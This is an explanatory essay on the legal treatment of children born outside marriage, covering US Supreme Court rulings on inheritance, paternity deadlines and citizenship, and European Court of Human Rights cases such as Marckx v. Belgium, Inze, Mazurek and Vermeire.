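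New York accepted only a court order declaring paternity, made while the father was alive, in a case begun during the pregnancy or within two years of the birth. Robert Lalli had no such order, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him in *Lalli v. Lalli* (1978).

Powell, who had written *Trimble*, announced the result in an opinion that only two other justices joined. He treated the New York rule as a rule of evidence. It did not require the parents to marry, and Deta Mona would have inherited under it because of her 1973 order. New York's highest court, in *In re the Estate of Lalli*, had likewise distinguished Illinois's requirement that the parents marry from New York's requirement of a judicial finding. It had also denied that the statute was meant, "even in small part", to discourage births outside marriage.

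The reasons for the rule came from a state commission on estates, which reported in 1965. It reasoned that a father can answer a claim, submit evidence and defend his reputation only while he is alive, and that a person who appears only when there is money to divide has a motive to lie. The commission also worried about children nobody had heard of, because if every nonmarital child were an heir, a court would have to notify every such child before settling an estate. One judge who had taken part in the discussions asked how anyone could notify a child whose existence the family did not suspect, and feared that no title to land would ever be safe.

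Brennan replied that New York could publish a notice and set a short deadline for claims. To catch liars, it could require clear and convincing evidence, or even proof beyond reasonable doubt. His best argument was that the rule made inheritance "virtually impossible" for the children whose fathers had treated them best, because nobody was likely to seek a court order in those families. Welfare agencies pursue fathers who don't pay. A mother whose partner supports the child has no reason to sue him, a child who loves his father is unlikely to sue him either, and a man who never makes a will is unlikely to bring a paternity case against himself.

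Powell conceded that the law seemed unfair to a child who could prove paternity without disrupting the estate, but said that few legal categories avoid every unfair result. He also thought Robert's document was weaker evidence than it looked. New York apparently required such a document before a minor could marry, Mario had not sworn to its contents, and he might have used the same words for Robert's half-brother, who lived in the household but was not Mario's son. These criticisms of the document are fair, but they do not explain why a judge could not have weighed it together with the witnesses and the years of support.

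Marriage also mattered more than Powell claimed. If a child's parents married after the birth, New York treated the child as legitimate and did not require the order, even if the marriage later proved void. Powell answered that such a child had to prove the marriage and the identity of both parents. But a wedding years after a birth is not much better evidence of paternity than a father's open acknowledgment.

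### The father's own claim: *Parham v. Hughes*

Lemuel Parham and his mother died in the same car crash in Georgia. His father had signed the birth certificate, paid support and visited regularly. He sued the other driver. Georgia let the mother of a nonmarital child sue over the child's death, but a father could do so only if he had legitimated the child by petitioning a court, which Lemuel's father had not done.

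The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Parham*. Justice Stewart, writing for four justices, accepted the argument of *Weber* that a child cannot help his status, but he reasoned that this father was responsible for that status and had failed to change it. Stewart therefore saw nothing unjust in society expressing its disapproval by refusing the father the claim. Justice Powell supplied the fifth vote on narrower grounds, because the father could have removed the obstacle with a simple petition while the mother was available to confirm or dispute his paternity.

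Justice Byron White, dissenting, attacked Stewart's argument that mothers and fathers were in different situations because only fathers could legitimate a child. By that logic, he wrote, a state could require only women to pass a course before driving a taxi, if it admitted only women to the course. He also thought the case raised no concern comparable to the fear of endless litigation over land, because a careless driver has no special claim to protection from a trial and the plaintiff has to prove that he is the father anyway.

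*Parham* fits poorly with *Glona*, in which the Court had called it far-fetched that denying a mother damages for her son's death would discourage births outside marriage. Denying damages to fathers is no more likely to discourage them. *Parham* makes sense as a rule about proof of paternity, which is how Powell treated it, but Stewart's remarks about disapproval would justify a penalty even if it deterred nobody.

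### How long a child has to prove paternity

After *Gomez*, Texas had to let nonmarital children seek support from their fathers. Its legislature first offered only a procedure for fathers who volunteered. When state courts found that inadequate, the legislature allowed paternity suits, but only if they were filed before the child's first birthday. The mother in *Mills v. Habluetzel*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1982, had sued when her child was 19 months old.

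Rehnquist, who had dissented in *Weber* and *Trimble*, wrote the opinion striking the limit down, and no justice dissented. He held that a deadline must leave a reasonable opportunity to sue and be substantially related to the state's interest in avoiding stale or fraudulent claims. The Texas limit met neither condition. In her child's first year a mother may be short of money, still attached to the father or afraid of her family's disapproval, and no important evidence is certain to disappear in twelve months.

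Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the state also had an interest in letting true claims succeed, because a child whose father pays support is less likely to need welfare. In 1983 the Court unanimously struck down Tennessee's two-year limit on such claims.

The last case was *Clark v. Jeter*. Cherlyn Clark sued Gene Jeter for child support in Pennsylvania in 1983, when her daughter Tiffany was ten. A blood test put the probability that he was the father at 99.3 per cent, but the trial court ruled for him because the state had a six-year limit on such suits. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment. Justice O'Connor was not sure whether six years gave a reasonable opportunity to sue, so she relied on inconsistencies in Pennsylvania law. The state let a nonmarital child prove paternity at any age in order to inherit, and it put no time limit on a father's suit to establish paternity.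 These rules weakened its argument that support suits needed a six-year limit because evidence of paternity became unreliable.

In *Clark*, the Court also settled on intermediate scrutiny. According to *Nonmarital Children*, the two earlier rulings on deadlines had done little to clear up the confusion about the standard.

### How well does the pattern hold?

| Case | Rule | Vote | Result | Could the claimant win with undisputed paternity alone? |
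|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Labine* (1971) | Father's relatives inherit before an acknowledged child | 5–4 | Upheld | No |
| *Lucas* (1976) | Some nonmarital children must prove dependence | 6–3 | Upheld | No, but proof of dependence was enough |
| *Trimble* (1977) | Parents must marry before a child can inherit from the father | 5–4 | Struck down | No |
| *Lalli* (1978) | Court order needed in the father's lifetime | 5–4 | Upheld | No |
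| *Parham* (1979) | Father must have legitimated the child to sue over its death | 5–4 | Upheld | No |
| *Mills* (1982) | One year to start a paternity suit | 9–0 | Struck down | No, if the suit was late |
| *Clark* (1988) | Six years to start a paternity suit | 9–0 | Struck down | No, if the suit was late |

From *Weber* onwards, states lost when they penalized children to punish or influence their parents, but could win when they required timely proof of paternity. *Labine* does not fit this pattern, but *Trimble* largely displaced its reasoning. *Lucas* fits if proof of dependence also counts. The constitutional commentary that Chan Robles reposted, however, describes the cases' common rationale as unclear and "not wholly consistent".

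*Lalli* is the hardest case to classify. New York's requirement resembles the rules of proof in its purpose, since the state was not trying to make anyone marry, but its effect is closer to that of the law in *Trimble*, because a child with good evidence still lost. Robert could not have complied by himself, because the two-year limit expired when he was a toddler, although the justices did not rule on that part of the statute.

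The Court accepted only a narrow version of the responsibility argument, which covers burdens that a state imposes because somebody misbehaved. That version does not apply to Robert's case, because nobody was punishing Mario. A broader version, under which children should not lose money through their parents' failure to act, would forbid the New York rule as firmly as the Illinois one.

Only Powell changed sides between *Trimble* and *Lalli*, although Stewart agreed with him that the two statutes differed significantly. Of the other eight justices, four voted for the child in both cases and four voted against. Karst, in *Lalli v. Lalli 439 U.S. 259 (1978)*, concluded that the fragmented *Lalli* decision had confused the law further.

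### What genetic tests changed

Early blood tests could rule a man out as the father but could not prove that he was. If a test excludes 90 per cent of men who are not the father, one falsely accused man in ten will still pass. The probability that a man who passes is the father also depends on how likely he was to be the father before the test. If that prior probability is *p*, and the test excludes a share *e* of non-fathers but never the true father, the probability after a pass is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)).

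| Share of non-fathers excluded | Prior 50% | Prior 10% | Prior 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.9% | 52.6% | 9.2% |
| 99% | 99.0% | 91.7% | 50.3% |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

Before any test, the probability that a man is the father might be high if he lived with the mother. It is much lower when a stranger makes a claim against a rich man's estate, so a test that is 90 per cent accurate proves almost nothing in that case.

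This explains why the justices disagreed about the tests in *Mills*. Rehnquist wrote in a footnote that a man the tests did not exclude would still need witnesses while their memories were fresh. O'Connor emphasised that the tests would clear over 90 per cent of wrongly accused men, greatly reducing the danger of false claims. In *Clark*, she cited a congressional report that newer tests excluded over 99 per cent of such men, whatever the child's age.

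Genetic testing weakened the argument in *Lalli* about false claims by making them easy to expose, sometimes even after the man's death, from stored tissue or his relatives' DNA. It did much less to weaken the argument about unknown heirs, because a test can't reveal a child nobody knows about. The possibility of unknown heirs can justify a deadline for claims against an estate, but not the rejection of a son who is already in court. New York changed its statute in the early 1980s to let a child inherit on clear and convincing evidence of paternity if the father had openly acknowledged the child, much as Brennan had suggested.

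### The Uniform Parentage Act

State legislatures did more than the Court to remove the remaining distinctions. In 1973 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for states to adopt, approved the Uniform Parentage Act. Harry Krause, who had worked on *Levy*, was its main drafter. Black had cited Krause's earlier proposal in a footnote to *Labine* while insisting that reform was the legislature's job.

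Under the Act, the legal tie between parent and child was the same whether or not the parents were married. The Act presumed that a man was the father if he was married to the mother, had taken the child into his home and openly treated it as his own, or had filed a written acknowledgment. Robert Lalli would have had a strong case under the second presumption if Mario had taken him in as a child. A child with no presumed father could sue until three years after reaching adulthood, but the Act did not extend the deadlines for claims against estates.

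Nineteen states had the Act in force by 2000, and others copied parts of it. The Commission's 2002 revision gave genetic testing a formal role. It identified a man as the father if testing showed at least a 99 per cent probability of paternity, calculated from a prior probability of 50 per cent, unless other genetic results contradicted this.

### Children of American fathers abroad

Citizenship law kept stricter rules for fathers even after DNA testing had made paternity easy to prove. A child born abroad to an unmarried American mother became a citizen at birth if the mother had lived in the United States for a year. If only the father was American, he also had to promise in writing to support the child, and before the child turned 18, the child had to be legitimated, the father had to acknowledge paternity under oath, or a court had to establish it.

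Tuan Anh Nguyen was born in Vietnam, and his American father raised him in Texas from the age of five. Neither had completed the formalities when the government tried to deport Nguyen after criminal convictions. A DNA test then proved that they were father and son, but in *Nguyen v. INS* (2001) the Supreme Court upheld the rule five to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that Congress could want not only biological proof but also to ensure that father and child had a chance to form a real relationship, which a mother has from birth. O'Connor dissented, arguing that a form signed before the eighteenth birthday is poor evidence of a relationship and that Nguyen had actually had one with his father.

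*Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017) concerned how long the parent must have lived in the United States before the birth. The law required one year for an unmarried mother but ten for an unmarried father, including five after he turned 14. The claimant's father had fallen 20 days short of those five years. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg held that the difference was unconstitutional sex discrimination, but she removed it by applying the longer period to mothers in future, until Congress chose otherwise. The ruling therefore did not give the claimant citizenship, and some children later born to unmarried American mothers would no longer qualify for it.

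### Equal children, privileged marriage

Serena Mayeri's earlier articles criticised the Court for condemning penalties on children without questioning the preference for marriage. Her book *Marital Privilege* (2025) extends that argument to the whole period. She argues that reformers made marriage more equal between the sexes and removed many penalties for living outside it, but kept public and private benefits dependent on marriage. This disadvantaged those who could not or did not marry, who were disproportionately poor and Black families.

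In *Califano v. Boles* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that could leave a child worse off because his parents had not married. Social Security paid an allowance to a widow who was raising a dead worker's child, but not to a woman who had lived with him unmarried. The son in the case received his own benefit, but his mother received no allowance, so their household was poorer than a widow's would have been. Justice Rehnquist wrote for a majority of five that the allowance was for the mother and affected the child only incidentally.

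Solangel Maldonado, in *Illegitimate Harm* (2011), argues that the law still directly disadvantages children born outside marriage. Her examples include inheritance law, citizenship law, and rules in some states that let courts order divorced parents, but not parents who never married, to help pay for college. She also thinks each surviving distinction helps preserve the old stigma. This effect is harder to establish than the financial loss, since many people who look down on these families have probably never heard of the rules.

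Defenders of marriage-based rules can start from Justice Harlan's concurrence in *Labine*. He thought it entirely reasonable for a man to owe more to the children of his marriage than to "the products of a casual liaison", because he took on that duty by marrying. This is a serious argument when applied to obligations between adults, who may stay unmarried because they do not want a spouse's obligations. A law that imposed those obligations anyway would override their choice. If the law relies on marriage certificates, officials also don't have to decide which couples were close enough to count.

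Harlan's argument works much less well for children, as Brennan pointed out at the time. Marriage is an agreement between two adults, and the child of an unmarried couple has no chance to accept or decline its terms. Rita Vincent was also not the product of a casual relationship, since her parents lived together until her father died. The allowance in *Boles* is the harder case, because the mother had chosen not to marry, although the child had no part in that choice. Congress paid it only to widows who had a child to care for, so the child's needs seem a better basis for deciding who should receive it than whether the parents had married.

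## Marckx v. Belgium (1979): a right to family life from birth

Alexandra Marckx was born near Antwerp on 16 October 1973, but under Belgian law she had no legal mother until 29 October. Her mother, Paula Marckx, an unmarried 47-year-old journalist, reported the birth and looked after her from the start. The birth certificate had to name Paula, but because she was unmarried, the entry created no legal tie between them. If she had been married, it would have made her Alexandra's legal mother.

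An unmarried mother could establish a legal tie to her child by recognition, either in a notary's deed or, at no charge, in a note on the birth record. If she did not, the child had to sue to prove who her mother was. While the child was a minor, her guardian had to bring the case with the consent of a "family council", a group of relatives chaired by a judge. After coming of age, the child had five years to sue. The government estimated that about a quarter of unmarried mothers never recognised their children, a figure Marckx thought too high.

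On 26 October a judge summoned Marckx to discuss a guardian for the baby and explained recognition, including its effect on Alexandra's inheritance. She recognised her daughter three days later. According to the Council of Europe's *Marckx v. Belgium*, when she complained about the law, an official told her that women always protest but never act. In March 1974 she applied to the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases before they could reach the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. She and Alexandra asked for one Belgian franc each.

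### The price of recognition

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Marckx v. Belgium* (1979) describes how Belgian law treated a recognised nonmarital child as only an "exceptional heir", who had to ask a court for possession of the estate and normally received less than a marital child would.

Suppose a mother died without a will, leaving 120,000 francs, one child and a cousin, but no other descendants and no parents, grandparents or siblings. A marital child would inherit everything. A recognised nonmarital child would get at most three-quarters, or 90,000 francs, and the mother could halve that share during her lifetime. She could not increase it, because the Civil Code barred the child from receiving more by gift or will than the intestacy rules allowed.

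If the mother had never recognised the child, the law would have treated them as strangers. The child would have inherited nothing automatically, but the mother could have left her the whole estate unless a relative was entitled to a reserved share.

| Child's position | Share without a will (francs) | Most the mother could leave by will (francs) |
|---|---|---|
| Marital | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Nonmarital, recognised | 90,000 | 90,000 |
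| Nonmarital, not recognised | 0 | 120,000 |
| Nonmarital, recognised, then adopted by the mother | 120,000 | 120,000 |

Recognition therefore gave a child 90,000 francs if her mother died without a will, but cost her 30,000 francs if her mother wanted to leave her everything. Alexandra would have received less than the child in the example because her mother had a sister, and the maximum share was three-quarters only when the mother had no siblings.

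Adoption, the last row of the table, was the only remedy for a mother who stayed single. Marckx adopted her own daughter, Alexandra, in October 1974, but the procedure involved official inquiries and some expense, and did not end until April 1975. Alexandra then had the same rights in her mother's estate as a child born in marriage, but she still could not inherit from her grandmother or aunt if they left no will. She could have gained that right only if her mother had married.

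Judge Denise Bindschedler-Robert, who dissented in part, thought the mother's dilemma came from poorly coordinated rules and that legislators had not meant to discourage recognition. Her explanation is plausible but does not help Belgium much. A state can at least try to defend a penalty it chose for a reason, but the government offered no specific argument for limiting what an unmarried mother could leave her child.

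### Duties to act

The Court first held that an unmarried woman and her baby had a family life protected by Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because Article 8 protects "everyone" and Article 14 forbids discrimination based on birth. Marckx had also cared for her daughter Alexandra continuously, so their family life was real.

The harder problem was that no official had interfered with Marckx's family life. Nobody had taken her baby away or stopped her from raising the child. If Article 8 only required governments to leave families alone, the case would have failed.

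The European Court of Human Rights held that respect for family life may also involve "positive obligations", or duties to act. A state's rules about the tie between an unmarried mother and her child must let them lead a normal family life. In particular, the law must make it possible for the child to become part of the family "from the moment of birth", though the state can choose how.

The Court added that a law that fails this test breaches the first paragraph of Article 8, so there is no need to consider the second. The second paragraph lists the grounds on which a state may interfere with family life, such as public safety and the protection of morals. Belgium therefore could not use those grounds to excuse a failure to provide a legal tie. The Court gave little argument for this large consequence.

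The Court then applied the principle to the mother and daughter separately. It accepted that recognition was easy, but objected that Marckx needed it only because the law refused to acknowledge her fully as the mother from the birth. It also held that making her choose between a legal tie to her daughter and the freedom to provide for her was incompatible with respect for family life. Alexandra's own means of establishing the tie was a lawsuit, which was slow and depended on other people. The Court found a breach even though she had been legally motherless for only thirteen days.

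Judge Franz Matscher accepted that states have positive obligations but saw no breach of this one. A mother could recognise her child by adding a declaration to the birth certificate, and he thought this was too small an inconvenience to hinder anyone's family life. His argument is persuasive about the formality alone, but it is weaker once recognition also brings disadvantages, and it does not cover a child whose mother never makes the declaration.

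### Grandparents, gifts and wills

The second part of the judgment concerned the wider family. Even a recognised child was legally a stranger to her mother's relatives, with a few exceptions. The law did not expressly require grandparents to support her. If her mother died, her guardian would decide whether she could marry before 21, a decision that grandparents would have made for a marital child. In 1966, Belgium's highest ordinary court, the Court of Cassation, had already softened the rule by holding that grandparents could have access to a nonmarital grandchild because of the affection that comes with blood ties.

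The Court held that family life includes at least the ties between near relatives, such as grandparents and grandchildren, and that the state must let these ties develop normally. The government objected that there was no evidence of any relationship between Alexandra and her grandmother, who had died when the girl was ten months old. The Court replied that nothing proved there was none, and that Alexandra apparently knew her aunt. This was a weak basis for finding a breach, and Judge Thór Vilhjálmsson reasonably objected that the applicants had not shown any family life with these relatives for the law to respect.

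The third part was about property. The Court held that inheritance between near relatives belongs to family life, because family life has a material side, as duties of maintenance show. But Article 8 does not entitle a child to a share of a parent's estate, or a mother to leave her child whatever she likes. A state may restrict both, but Belgium could not restrict them only when the mother was unmarried. The Court also thought it discriminatory that an unmarried mother had to adopt her own daughter to avoid these restrictions.

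| Issue | Breach of Article 8 alone? | Breach of Articles 8 and 14 together? |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation: Paula | Yes, 10–5 | Yes, 11–4 |
| Affiliation: Alexandra | Yes, 12–3 | Yes, 13–2 |
| Wider family: both | Yes, 12–3 | Yes, 13–2 |
| Property: Alexandra | No, unanimous | Yes, 13–2 |
| Property: Paula | No, unanimous | Yes, 13–2 |

Paula Marckx also relied on the right to the peaceful enjoyment of her possessions, in the Convention's first protocol. The Court held by ten votes to five that this includes the right to give property away, and that Belgium had discriminated against her in the exercise of that right. Alexandra could not use the same article because it protects only what people already own, not what they hope to inherit. By nine votes to six, the judges refused the two francs because they considered the ruling itself sufficient satisfaction.

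### Why equal treatment would not have been enough

The middle column of the table matters because Belgium could have ended the discrimination over affiliation without helping Alexandra, by requiring married mothers to recognise their children too. Every baby in the country would then have had no legal mother for a few days.

An argument based only on equality does not rule that out. In *Sessions v. Morales-Santana*, the U.S. Supreme Court cured discrimination by applying the harsher rule to unmarried mothers as well as fathers. Article 8 rules out that remedy for affiliation, because the child has a claim to a legal tie with her family regardless of what other children have.

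The same protection does not extend to inheritance. If Belgium had abolished inheritance by all children, Alexandra could not have complained under Article 8. Her claim to inherit from her mother was only a claim to be treated like a marital child, whereas her claim to a legal mother did not depend on how Belgium treated marital children.

### Supporting marriage

To justify a difference in treatment under Article 14, a state must be pursuing a legitimate aim by proportionate means.

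Belgium first argued that requiring an unmarried mother to recognise her child protected the child. The government said that a married couple promise to raise their children, but nobody can be sure that a single woman is willing to, and it would be dangerous to give a baby to someone who has shown no wish to care for it. The Court replied that most unmarried mothers are willing to care for their children, and the government's own estimate implied that three-quarters of these mothers recognised them. Some married women do not want their babies either, yet the law made them mothers automatically.

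The government also argued that the law was meant to support the traditional family. In paragraph 40 the Court accepted this aim as "legitimate or even praiseworthy", but held that a state may not pursue it by measures whose "object or result" is to prejudice families formed outside marriage. Members of both kinds of family have the same rights under Article 8.

The word "result" means Belgium could not defend itself by showing that it intended no harm. The paragraph is also stricter than an ordinary proportionality test, which would weigh the benefit to marriage against the harm to unmarried mothers and their children. The Court did not ask whether the rules led anyone to marry, so even good evidence that they did would apparently not have justified the rules.

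Paragraph 40 is more sensibly read as allowing a state to favour marriage, but not by damaging the family ties that Article 8 protects. Read literally, it would forbid almost any advantage for married couples, since a tax allowance for a married family leaves an unmarried one relatively worse off. The Court cannot have meant this, because elsewhere in the judgment it refused to hold that Article 12, which protects the right to marry, requires unmarried parents to have all the rights of a married couple.

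### Present-day conditions

When European states drafted the Convention in 1950, many of them considered it normal to distinguish between families inside and outside marriage, which supported the government's case. The Court conceded this point in paragraph 41 but held that judges must interpret the Convention "in the light of present-day conditions", a principle it had adopted the year before. The laws of most member states were moving towards the maxim *mater semper certa est* ("the mother is always certain"), which makes a woman the legal mother of any child she bears.

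The Court's evidence was uneven. It cited two treaties on the subject, but only four states had ratified each of them. Belgium had signed only one and ratified neither. The Court saw no reason to think that the other states rejected equality, and took the mere existence of the treaties as a sign of common ground. A government that had declined to ratify a treaty might reasonably object to this use of it.

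National laws were better evidence. In February 1978 the Belgian government had introduced a bill in parliament to make all children equal. Its explanatory statement listed West Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, France, Italy and Switzerland as countries that already had almost complete equality, and called Belgium's rules a "flagrant exception" to equality before the law. This made it difficult for the government to argue in Strasbourg that the distinction was reasonable.

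This reading of the Convention let the Court protect children its drafters had not had in mind. It also made that protection depend partly on what other governments were doing, so a child who brought the same complaint in 1955 would probably have lost.

### What the Court did not say about fault

In paragraphs 31 to 43, which contain the main principles and the ruling on affiliation, the Court discussed respect for family life and the justification for treating families differently. It did not rely on Alexandra's innocence, and these paragraphs do not mention that a child is not to blame for her parents' conduct, which was the central moral argument in *Weber*.

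A few passages come close. The Court wrote that a nonmarital child has as much interest in a legal tie to her mother as a marital child has. It held that protecting the "tranquillity" of marital families could not justify taking away a child's fundamental rights. On adoption, it objected that the child was left "entirely at the mercy" of the parent's initiative because she could not apply herself. That objection concerns her lack of control, which is related to her lack of guilt but distinct from it. Bindschedler-Robert went a little further in her separate opinion, writing that the fact that Alexandra's mother had caused the delay was irrelevant to Alexandra's claim.

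The result for Paula Marckx is stronger evidence that the reasoning does not depend on innocence. She was the adult whose conduct the law disfavoured, and she won on nearly every point that her daughter did. The Strasbourg majority did not ask whether she had behaved responsibly, whereas the father in *Parham* lost the same year partly because four justices held him responsible for his son's status.

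This approach needs no evidence on whether penalties reduce births, so it avoids the difficulties about deterrence. Its weakness is that it relies on an existing family. Marckx had looked after Alexandra since birth, and Vilhjálmsson observed that no legal rule can give a child a worthwhile family life if the mother does not want one. A child whose mother abandoned her on the first day is as blameless as Alexandra but would find it harder to show that the state had failed to respect her family life. The Court's remarks about every child's interest in a legal tie suggest that it might have protected her too, but it did not have to decide that question.

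### Fitzmaurice's dissent

Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, the British judge, thought that Article 8 had nothing to do with the case because it was "not for the regulation of the civil status of babies". He argued that its drafters were thinking of the police states of the previous decades and "the four o'clock in the morning rat-a-tat on the door", and that they wanted to stop searches, opened letters, hidden microphones and governments that made children inform on their parents.

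He conceded that the wording was wider than this original purpose but insisted that family life meant daily life at home. He argued that relatives can live happily together without legal ties, while people who have such ties may never meet. He also pointed out that the drafters gave marriage an article of its own, and thought they would have mentioned affiliation if they had meant to include it. If Article 8 did not apply, the complaint of discrimination under Article 14 failed too.

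Fitzmaurice was probably right about what the drafters had in mind, but his sharp distinction between family law and family life is harder to accept. A legal tie may make no difference on an ordinary day, but it decides who looks after a child when the mother dies and whether the child can keep her home. He nearly conceded this in a postscript. He voted that the applicants were not victims, because Marckx had recognised her daughter within two weeks, but he accepted that if her death had prevented recognition, one or both of them could have been victims of a breach of any article that applied.

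Fitzmaurice's best argument was that a woman who had a child against her will could reasonably be allowed to choose whether to become its legal mother, with the authorities taking over if she refused. The majority hardly dealt with this. But Belgian law did not really give unmarried women that choice, because the child or a guardian could sue to establish maternity, and it gave married women no choice at all. Fitzmaurice dismissed the point about married women by calling unwanted children "an occupational hazard of marriage". A state that wants to protect women who don't want their children can let any mother give up a child for adoption, without leaving the legal status of willing mothers' children in doubt.

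He also objected that states must be free to change their attitudes "in their own good time".

### Estates already settled

The government warned that the judgment could upset thousands of inheritances. The Convention had bound Belgium since June 1955. If the inheritance rules were incompatible with it, relatives might have divided estates unlawfully for 24 years, and Belgian law allowed 30 years to challenge a division. The government argued that the only alternative was for the Court to say exactly when the Convention's requirements had changed.

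In paragraph 58, the Court held that the principle of legal certainty excused Belgium from reopening "legal acts or situations" that predated the judgment of 13 June 1979. Governments had long regarded rules that disadvantaged children born outside marriage as normal, and as late as December 1967 the Commission had rejected outright a challenge to two of the Belgian articles at issue in Marckx. Judge João Pinheiro Farinha disagreed because he thought the Court should decide the case in front of it and leave other estates to national judges.

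The compromise protected people who had relied on the old law, but it disadvantaged children whom that law had treated just as badly as Alexandra. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Vermeire v. Belgium* (1991) shows how arbitrary the cutoff could be. Astrid Vermeire's grandparents had raised her after her father's death. One died in 1975 and the other in 1980, and her two cousins, who were born within marriage, received both estates in a single division. Vermeire had a valid claim only to her share of the estate of the grandparent who died in 1980.

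### The reform of 1987

Belgium took almost eight years after the judgment to change its law. Fierens (2005), in *L’influence de la Convention européenne des droits de l’Homme sur le Livre*, reports that several Belgian judges meanwhile stopped applying the rules that Strasbourg had condemned, until the Court of Cassation intervened. It held that judges could enforce Article 8 directly when it required the state to keep out of family life, but not when it required the state to act. A duty to act left too many options open, it reasoned, so only parliament could carry it out.

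The reasoning that succeeded in Strasbourg therefore made the judgment harder to enforce in Belgium. A right to a legal framework for family life requires more than equal treatment, but a judge cannot easily create that framework. It is much easier to compare a woman's inheritance with her cousins', so in *Vermeire* the European Court of Human Rights relied on the ban on discrimination, which it thought precise enough for any Belgian court to apply. It rejected the government's argument that parliament had needed time to revise the whole area of law.

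Belgium's Act of 31 March 1987 came into force that June. In *Marckx Case* (1988), the resolution with which the Committee of Ministers ended its supervision of the judgment, Belgium reported that a child's mother was now the woman named on the birth certificate, so she no longer had to recognise the child. Children and their relatives had the same rights and duties towards each other however the law had established parentage. The Act also repealed the articles that had reduced nonmarital children's inheritance.

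The new law kept the old inheritance rules for anyone who had died before it took effect. In July 1991 Belgium's constitutional court, the Cour d'arbitrage (1991), held that applying those rules to deaths from 13 June 1979 onwards violated the Belgian constitution.

The Act left some discrimination against children born outside marriage in place, although the Council of Europe's *Incidences des arrêts ou des affaires*, a list of the effects of Strasbourg judgments, credits it with eliminating "all discrimination concerning illegitimate children". Fierens lists more than a dozen later rulings against parts of Belgium's family law, most of them concerning the reforms of 1987. One dealt with children who had no legal father and claimed maintenance from the man who had conceived them. They had to sue within three years of their birth or of his last voluntary payment, a deadline that other children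 seeking support from their fathers did not face. In May 2004, when Alexandra Marckx was 30, the constitutional court found this deadline discriminatory.

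## Rulings since Marckx and laws that still distinguish

*Marckx* did not settle how strong a reason a state needs to treat nonmarital children worse than marital ones. The European Court of Human Rights gave an answer eight years later, in a dispute over a neglected farm in the Austrian province of Carinthia.

### The farm in Carinthia

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Inze v. Austria* (1987) concerned Maximilian Inze, who was born outside marriage in 1942 and lived on his mother's farm until he was 23. After his birth, she married, and in 1954 she had another son, Manfred. When she died without a will in 1975, Austria's Civil Code gave each son three-eighths of her estate and her widower a quarter. But a provincial law of 1903 did not let heirs split up a farm of this size. One heir had to take it and pay the others for their shares, and marital children came before nonmarital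 ones, so Manfred got the farm.

The sons' shares were less equal than they looked, because the law kept the farm's price low enough for the new owner to afford the payments. An expert valued the farm at 331,040 schillings, which made a three-eighths share worth 124,140. Inze put its market value at 1,455,000, which would have made the same share worth 545,625. After losing in the Austrian courts, he settled for a piece of forest.

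Austria argued that most farmers would want a marital child to succeed them, that nonmarital children usually grew up elsewhere, and that the rule matched the convictions of country people. The Strasbourg judges replied that the first two points were generalisations, that Inze had in fact grown up on the farm, and that the third point merely reflected "the traditional outlook". The government had drafted a bill that would prefer heirs with farm training or those raised on the property. Those tests serve the aim of keeping farms going far better than whether an heir's parents were married. Manfred, the marital son, had an unskilled job, and a motocross club was using some of the land.

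The judges unanimously found discrimination. They held that only "very weighty reasons" could justify treating someone differently because of birth outside marriage, a standard they took from an earlier case about sex discrimination.

### The child of adultery

In 1972 France gave nonmarital children equal inheritance rights, except for most "adulterine" children, those with a parent who was married to someone else when they were conceived. If such a child inherited alongside marital children, he received half the share he would have had if all the children had been marital, and the others divided the rest.

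This exception looked especially arbitrary in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Mazurek v. France* (2000). Claude Mazurek was born in 1942, after his mother had separated from her husband but before they divorced. His half-brother Alain was also born outside marriage, in 1936, but their mother's wedding a year later legitimated him. After she died in 1990, Alain asked a court to limit Claude to a quarter of her estate, and it did. She had caught HIV from a blood transfusion, and Claude also received only a quarter of the compensation for her suffering.

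The French courts said the rule ensured that married parents honoured at least a minimum of their obligations to their marital family, and denied that it was aimed at children. It was an odd way to enforce those obligations, since the penalty took effect only after the unfaithful parent had died. That parent could also usually cancel it by legitimating or adopting the child. In 1999 a group of experts advising the French government pointed out that this left the child's fate to the person who had committed the adultery, and wrote that if anyone deserved punishment, it was the adulterers and not the child.

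The Strasbourg judges ruled unanimously for Mazurek. They relied first on changes in family life, French proposals for reform and a European trend towards equality, and declined to decide whether his mother had broken her marriage vows. They then added that "in any event" such a child "cannot be blamed for circumstances for which he or she is not responsible".

This is the responsibility argument, which the main reasoning in *Marckx* had left out. The words "in any event" make it a supporting reason, and the judges might well have reached the same result without it. But the child's innocence helps explain why the French rule was unfair, which the other reasons cannot do. The European trend, for example, shows only that the rule had become unusual.

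France had to pay Mazurek 376,034.61 francs, the difference between a quarter and a half of the estate, plus 20,000 francs for non-financial harm and his costs. He had earlier refused a settlement that dealt only with the money. Two judges therefore regretted that the majority had treated the matter as a property case and not examined his right to family life.

### Equality and estates already divided

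When a court or parliament ends discrimination in inheritance, it must decide what to do about people who have already inherited under the old rule. *Marckx* did not require Belgium to reopen earlier estates, and the European Court of Human Rights applied this strictly in *Vermeire*. By eight votes to one, the judges refused to reopen the estate of Astrid Vermeire's grandmother. The family had not distributed it until after *Marckx*, but Belgian law treated the distribution as taking effect when the grandmother died in 1975.

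France reformed its law within two years of *Mazurek*. An Act of December 2001 gave children of adultery equal inheritance rights, including in the estates of people who had already died, unless the heirs had divided the property before 4 December 2001. This exception denied Henry Fabris equal rights.

Fabris was born in 1943 to a married woman and a man who was not her husband. In 1970 his mother and her husband signed a deed dividing their property between their two marital children, and declared to the notary that they had no others. Fabris obtained a court ruling in 1983 that he was her son. She died in 1994, and in 1998 he sued his half-brother and half-sister for a share. The case was still pending when the new Act came into force. He won at first instance, but France's highest civil court held in 2007 that the division had become final when his mother died, seven years too early for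 him to benefit from the Act.

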